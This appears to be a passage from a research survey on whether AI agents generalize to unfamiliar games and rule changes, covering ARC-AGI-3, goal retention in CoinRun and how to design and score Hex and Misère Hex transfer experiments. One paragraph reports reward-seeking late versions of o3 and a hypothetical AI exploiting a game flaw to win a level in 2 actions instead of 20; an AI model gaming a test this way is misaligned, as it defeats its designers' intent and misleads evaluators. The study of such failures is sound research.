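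People also did much better than earlier models on two other benchmarks. *AI GameStore* (2026) had language models recreate 100 popular games from app stores. The best models scored less than a tenth of the human average on most of them. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025) introduced AutumnBench, in which players explore 43 small grid worlds with no reward. Players then have to fill in hidden parts of a recording, reach a goal, and notice when a rule has changed. People outperformed all three models. AutumnBench would probably have revealed Opus's mistake in ka59, because it tests a player's understanding separately from whether the player wins. Both studies tested models older than Astra, so they don't show how current models would do.

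### Do unfamiliar video games still defeat AI?

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarizes a paper by Julian Togelius and colleagues, who argue that no current approach can handle games in general. Reinforcement learning produces agents that fail after small changes to a game. Planning needs a fast, accurate simulation, which most video games don't provide. Language models do badly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at famous ones depend on elaborate software made for each game.

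The Atari results in an earlier section support the first point. The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence against the last one, at least for small games. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on games it had never seen, using a harness that contained no information about them. The ARC-AGI-3 results also weaken the argument about planning, because Schema and Astra built their own simulations while they played.

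Togelius and colleagues set a higher standard. They want an AI to learn any game it hasn't seen before in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether a model meets that standard because its games are short, nothing changes until the player acts, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A commercial video game may require quick reactions and plans that last for hours.

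A few results come closer to showing that agents can work out rules nobody tells them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the model had probably read a great deal about the first one. It is therefore too broad to say that AI fails at new games, but AI still can't learn just any new video game the way a person does.

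### Finding a goal and keeping one

ARC-AGI-3 hides both the rules and the goal, which makes it the hardest test so far of whether an agent can work out what a game rewards. The best models can now usually do this. This rules out one explanation for why agents fail when a game's goal changes, which is that they can only pursue goals they have practised.

Working out how to win a game in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a model keeps the goals its designers intended. The model has already been told to win, and finding the winning condition is a step towards following that instruction. It can adopt the goal of filling a container with paint, hold it for 20 minutes, and drop it when the next game starts. In CoinRun, the agent's goal came from training and was part of its weights. When researchers moved the coin, the agent had no instruction to consult and didn't learn from its failures during the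 test.

The two kinds of test also treat proxies differently. A player in the corridor that wrongly thinks the right-hand end is the goal can reconsider when the level doesn't end there. The score counts the extra steps as inefficiency, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that guessed the wrong goal from one that guessed correctly but planned a poor route.

A reward-seeking model, like the late versions of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' study, could also do very well at ARC-AGI-3, because anything that ends the level counts as success. The technical report discusses a hypothetical level that takes people 20 actions but that an AI finishes in 2 by exploiting a flaw in the game. The AI would get the highest possible score for that level, although the game's designers never meant anyone to win that way.

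## How should a rule-change experiment be designed so that its result can be read?

An agent may score low after a rule change because the new game is harder or because it had no way to learn the new rule, rather than because it generalizes poorly. A high score can also mislead, for instance if the comparison player was weak or if a language model's training data already described the supposedly new game. Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by running extra matches and choosing the games carefully.

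In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) argue that the same player should, in principle, be able to play well under both sets of rules. For example, a simulated robot that observes only the current positions and speeds of its joints can't tell when gravity has changed, so it needs either gravity as an extra input or a memory of its recent movements.

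A misère test needs the same safeguard. Researchers can train a separate agent on both versions of the game, with an input that specifies the winning condition. If that agent can't learn to play both, the problem is in the input or the network, and researchers can't draw conclusions about goals from a transfer test with the same set-up.

### A fair comparison player

Similar changes can make one game much harder and leave another almost unaffected. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, trained agents from scratch on 72 versions of three Atari games. Making the aliens invisible changed scores greatly in Space Invaders, but making the bricks invisible barely changed them in Breakout. The researchers therefore reported each transferred agent's score as a percentage of the score of a specialist agent trained on that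 version for 200 million steps.

This corrects for difficulty, but the percentage now depends on how good the specialist is. In Timed Breakout, where the player has to clear a wall of bricks as fast as possible, agents trained only on ordinary Breakout beat specialists that had the same amount of training. A score above 100% can therefore mean that the specialist learned badly, just as the perfect scores on large Hex boards partly reflected undertrained opponents. Researchers can guard against this by training the comparison player until it stops improving and also testing it against a fixed outside opponent, such as a plain tree search.

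An experiment that fine-tunes agents on the changed rules also needs a control group of new agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps. Rusu and colleagues trained both groups for 10 million steps. The fine-tuned agents did better in most versions, but in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the new agents also learned to play fairly well. Without the new agents for comparison, all of the fine-tuned agents' success in Freeway would have looked like transfer.

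If the agent uses tree search, some of its skill comes from the search and not from training. Researchers can measure this by testing the trained network without search and the same search without a trained network. Soemers and colleagues did something similar when they compared network designs on unchanged games. They had a trained network with 40 simulations per move play against a plain search with 800. If the network wins, search alone can't explain the win. When a language model writes the game's code for a search program, as in the work of Lehrach and colleagues, researchers should also test the model without the search. They should likewise test agents without any other help from a harness.

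### Which rules to train on and which to hold back

Kirk and colleagues distinguish three ways to test agents on generated levels. An agent can train on a single level, on a small set such as Procgen's 200, or on the full range apart from a few held-out levels. The last only checks whether the agent has memorized its training levels. If a random seed determines everything about a level, researchers can choose how many levels the agent sees but not what differs between them. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend combining generated layouts with settings that researchers control directly.

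Suppose an agent trains on ordinary Hex on 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 boards, and on Misère Hex only on 7×7. Researchers could then run four kinds of test:

| Test game | What is new |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Hex, 10×10 | A size between those in training (interpolation) |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | A familiar size and a familiar rule, never seen together (combinatorial interpolation) |
| Ordinary Hex, 15×15 | A size beyond those in training (extrapolation) |
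| Hex where the first player to hold two corners wins | A winning condition absent from training (also extrapolation) |

The table orders the kinds of test from easiest to hardest, as Kirk and colleagues expect them to rank. They see no reason for standard reinforcement learning to produce the right behaviour for an entirely new setting. Soemers and colleagues ran tests of the hardest kind when they studied transfer from ordinary Hex to Misère Hex, while XLand's new combinations of familiar predicates were an easier kind.

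Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 varied the starting state and 20 varied the reward, but none varied the reward alone. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) contains 121 invented board games, sorted by type of rule, that are useful for cleaner comparisons. In one, a player loses by making three in a row on a 4×4 board, and in another, only diagonal lines win. A researcher could pair each such game with an otherwise identical one that has the usual goal.

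### How far apart are two games?

An agent may cope with one new game and fail at another because the second is less like the game it trained on. Testing this explanation requires a measure of the distance between games. Stephenson and colleagues tried two measures, which had a correlation of 0.76 across all 560,211 pairs of games, but the researchers had no independent standard for choosing between them.

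Their measures are poorly suited to goal shifts. They weight the pieces' appearance as heavily as the rules, although the researchers note that appearance is irrelevant for training an agent. Also, 87 of the 499 concepts come from games between random players. Random players ignore the goal, so their games of Hex and Misère Hex have the same average length and fill the same cells.

*Mind the gap* (2026) discusses distances between the trees of possible moves in two games. One measure, edit distance, counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Another gives more weight to early moves than to late ones. Since Hex and Misère Hex allow the same sequences of moves, any measure that ignores who wins would put them at distance zero.

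Reversing the goal doesn't always change the best strategy much, however. In games where the last player to move wins, it changes the status of every final position, as *Word Subtraction Games* (2026) points out, but the effect on earlier positions varies. In Wythoff's game, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of two piles, or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The pile sizes below are the ones a skilful player tries to leave for the opponent:

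```
Ordinary:   (0,0)  (1,2)  (3,5)  (4,7)  (6,10)  ...
Misère:     (0,1)  (2,2)  (3,5)  (4,7)  (6,10)  ...
```

From (3,5) onwards the lists are identical, so the best strategy changes only when the piles are nearly empty. *A Variant of Wythoff's Game Defined by Hofstadter's G-Sequence* (2025) proves a similar result for a game that has the same moves but where a player loses by leaving two or fewer counters. When either pile has at least eight counters, the positions to aim for are the same as in ordinary Wythoff's game.

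A larger board may also leave the strategy unchanged, as it does with the mirror strategy for misère tic-tac-toe. Reversing the goal of 2×2 Hex, by contrast, makes every winning first move a losing one.

A more useful measure for a rule-change experiment would be how often the best move under the old rule becomes a mistake under the new one. Researchers could estimate this by giving the same positions to a strong player of each version. If the best move often becomes a mistake, an agent still pursuing the old goal is easy to detect. In misère Wythoff's game, by contrast, such an agent would play correctly almost to the end.

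### Keeping the new game new

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, argue that a new map or a different speed isn't enough to make a game new. They set three requirements for what they call novel games:

- The structure must be new, with rules, object properties or goals that the player has to discover or that change during play.
- Ordinary people must find the game intuitive and be able to learn it.
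- The set of games must be diverse, so that some require an understanding of physics or space and others an understanding of other players. Some should come with instructions or demonstrations and others with none.

A game becomes less novel as agents and their developers get to know it, so the researchers want benchmarks that keep generating new games. One way they suggest is to change the mechanics, objective or number of players in an existing game.

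They also propose measuring how fast an agent learns. A researcher can record the agent's score after a fixed number of attempts, the number of attempts it needs to reach the average human score, or the number of levels it has passed after a given number of steps. These measures can reveal benefits that a zero-shot test misses. For example, the 11×11 Hex network won no games of Misère Hex at first but did very well after fine-tuning. If a fresh network needs 10,000 practice games to reach a certain standard and a transferred one needs 2,000, the earlier training has reduced the practice needed by 80%.

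A completely new game is a poor test of whether an agent keeps an old goal, because there may be no particular old goal to look for. A familiar game with one altered rule is better for that purpose, but a language model may already have read about the variant. Researchers have several partial checks:

- They can keep the test games private. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, published only 10% of their 100 games. But people rated the games' mechanics as very similar to those of the popular originals, so a model might still know how to play them.
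- They can rename everything in the rules, as Świechowski and colleagues did, though a model may still recognize the game's structure.
- They can question the model about the game separately. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test on adventure games, GPT-4o showed signs of prior knowledge or invented details in 3 of 10 questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed none. GPT-4o still played worse, and in one case it knew what to do but didn't do it.
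- They can search large collections of text for fragments of the rules. The researchers behind *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) did this for rules they had invented, but say that ruling out prior exposure would be a substantial research project in itself. During their pilot, ChatGPT seemed to recall parts of the project weeks later, so even testing a model may expose it to the rules.

Another option is to choose a rule under which memories of the original game give the wrong answer, like the reversed tic-tac-toe rule Alam used.

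### A normalized transfer score

To compare results across games, researchers can place each score on a scale between two reference players. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe the usual scale for Atari, where a random player scores 0 and an average person scores 1. For a rule change, the upper reference can be an agent retrained on the new game:

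T = (agent − random) / (retrained − random).

In *Zero-Shot Transfer in Imitation Learning* (2023), a random player collected 353 points in a changed version of Super Mario, a transferred agent 556 and an agent trained on the changed version 1,726. The transferred agent got 32% of the trained agent's points, but subtracting the random player's points from both gives a normalized score of (556 − 353) / (1,726 − 353), or about 0.15. These are the best scores from each training run. Agarwal and colleagues warn against comparing best scores with scores from the end of training, because on one Atari benchmark, which of the two was reported mattered more than the difference between algorithms.

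### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose researchers train an agent on ordinary 7×7 Hex and on both the ordinary and misère versions of several other games, but never on Misère Hex. An input indicates which rule applies, so the agent has a reason to learn what "misère" means.

In the first match, the agent plays 300 games of Misère Hex against a moderately strong opponent. A random player wins 12% of games against this opponent, and an agent retrained on Misère Hex wins 72%. If the transferred agent wins 66%, its normalized score is (66 − 12) / (72 − 12) = 0.90.

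The researchers also want to know how well the agent achieves the old goal. Counting its completed chains would only repeat the first result, because every game of Misère Hex ends when the loser completes a chain.

They therefore run a second match in which they still tell the agent it is playing Misère Hex, but the opponent plays to win ordinary Hex and the ordinary rule decides the winner. An agent that ignores the new rule should do well, while one that follows it should play to lose. A random player wins 8% of these games, and the same agent wins 68% when told it is playing ordinary Hex, so the old-goal score is (agent's win percentage − 8) / (68 − 8).

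| Wins in first match | New-goal score | Wins in second match | Old-goal score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.90 | 2% | −0.10 | Pursues the new goal |
| 0% | −0.20 | 65% | 0.95 | Pursues the old goal |
| 14% | 0.03 | 9% | 0.02 | Has lost its skill |
| 36% | 0.40 | 35% | 0.45 | Mixes the two goals |

An agent with the old goal and an agent with no skill both fail the first match, but their results differ in the second. The mixed result requires a closer look at the games, because the agent might follow different goals in different games, or try to make a chain early in a game and avoid one near the end.

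An agent might also lose its skill only in the unusual positions that a misère opponent creates. The researchers could check this by starting some games of the second match from positions that arose in the first.

### What 0 wins in 300 games shows

If an agent's true chance of winning is p, its chance of winning none of n independent games is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

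p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For 300 games the limit is 0.99%, so the agent very probably wins less than one game in a hundred against that opponent.

Interpreting this result requires knowing how often a random player would win. In the illustration, a random player wins 12% of games and would almost never lose 300 in a row, so an agent with no wins must be doing something systematically wrong. Against a stronger opponent, a random player might win only 0.5% of games and would have a 22% chance of losing all 300. The same result then couldn't show whether the agent was pursuing its old goal or had lost its skill. Using a weaker opponent solves this problem.

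The formula also assumes that the games are independent. If both programs always choose the same move in the same position, all 300 games may be identical. With only ten different games, the limit rises to 26%. Researchers can avoid duplicates by starting the games from varied openings.

Testing one network on more games doesn't show how another network would turn out after the same training. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that reliable comparisons of median scores took about 50 to 100 training runs. They recommend reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single score. If five separately trained Hex networks all failed at Misère Hex, then by the same formula up to 45% of such networks could still succeed. If only one network were tested and it failed, the limit would be 95%, however many games it played.
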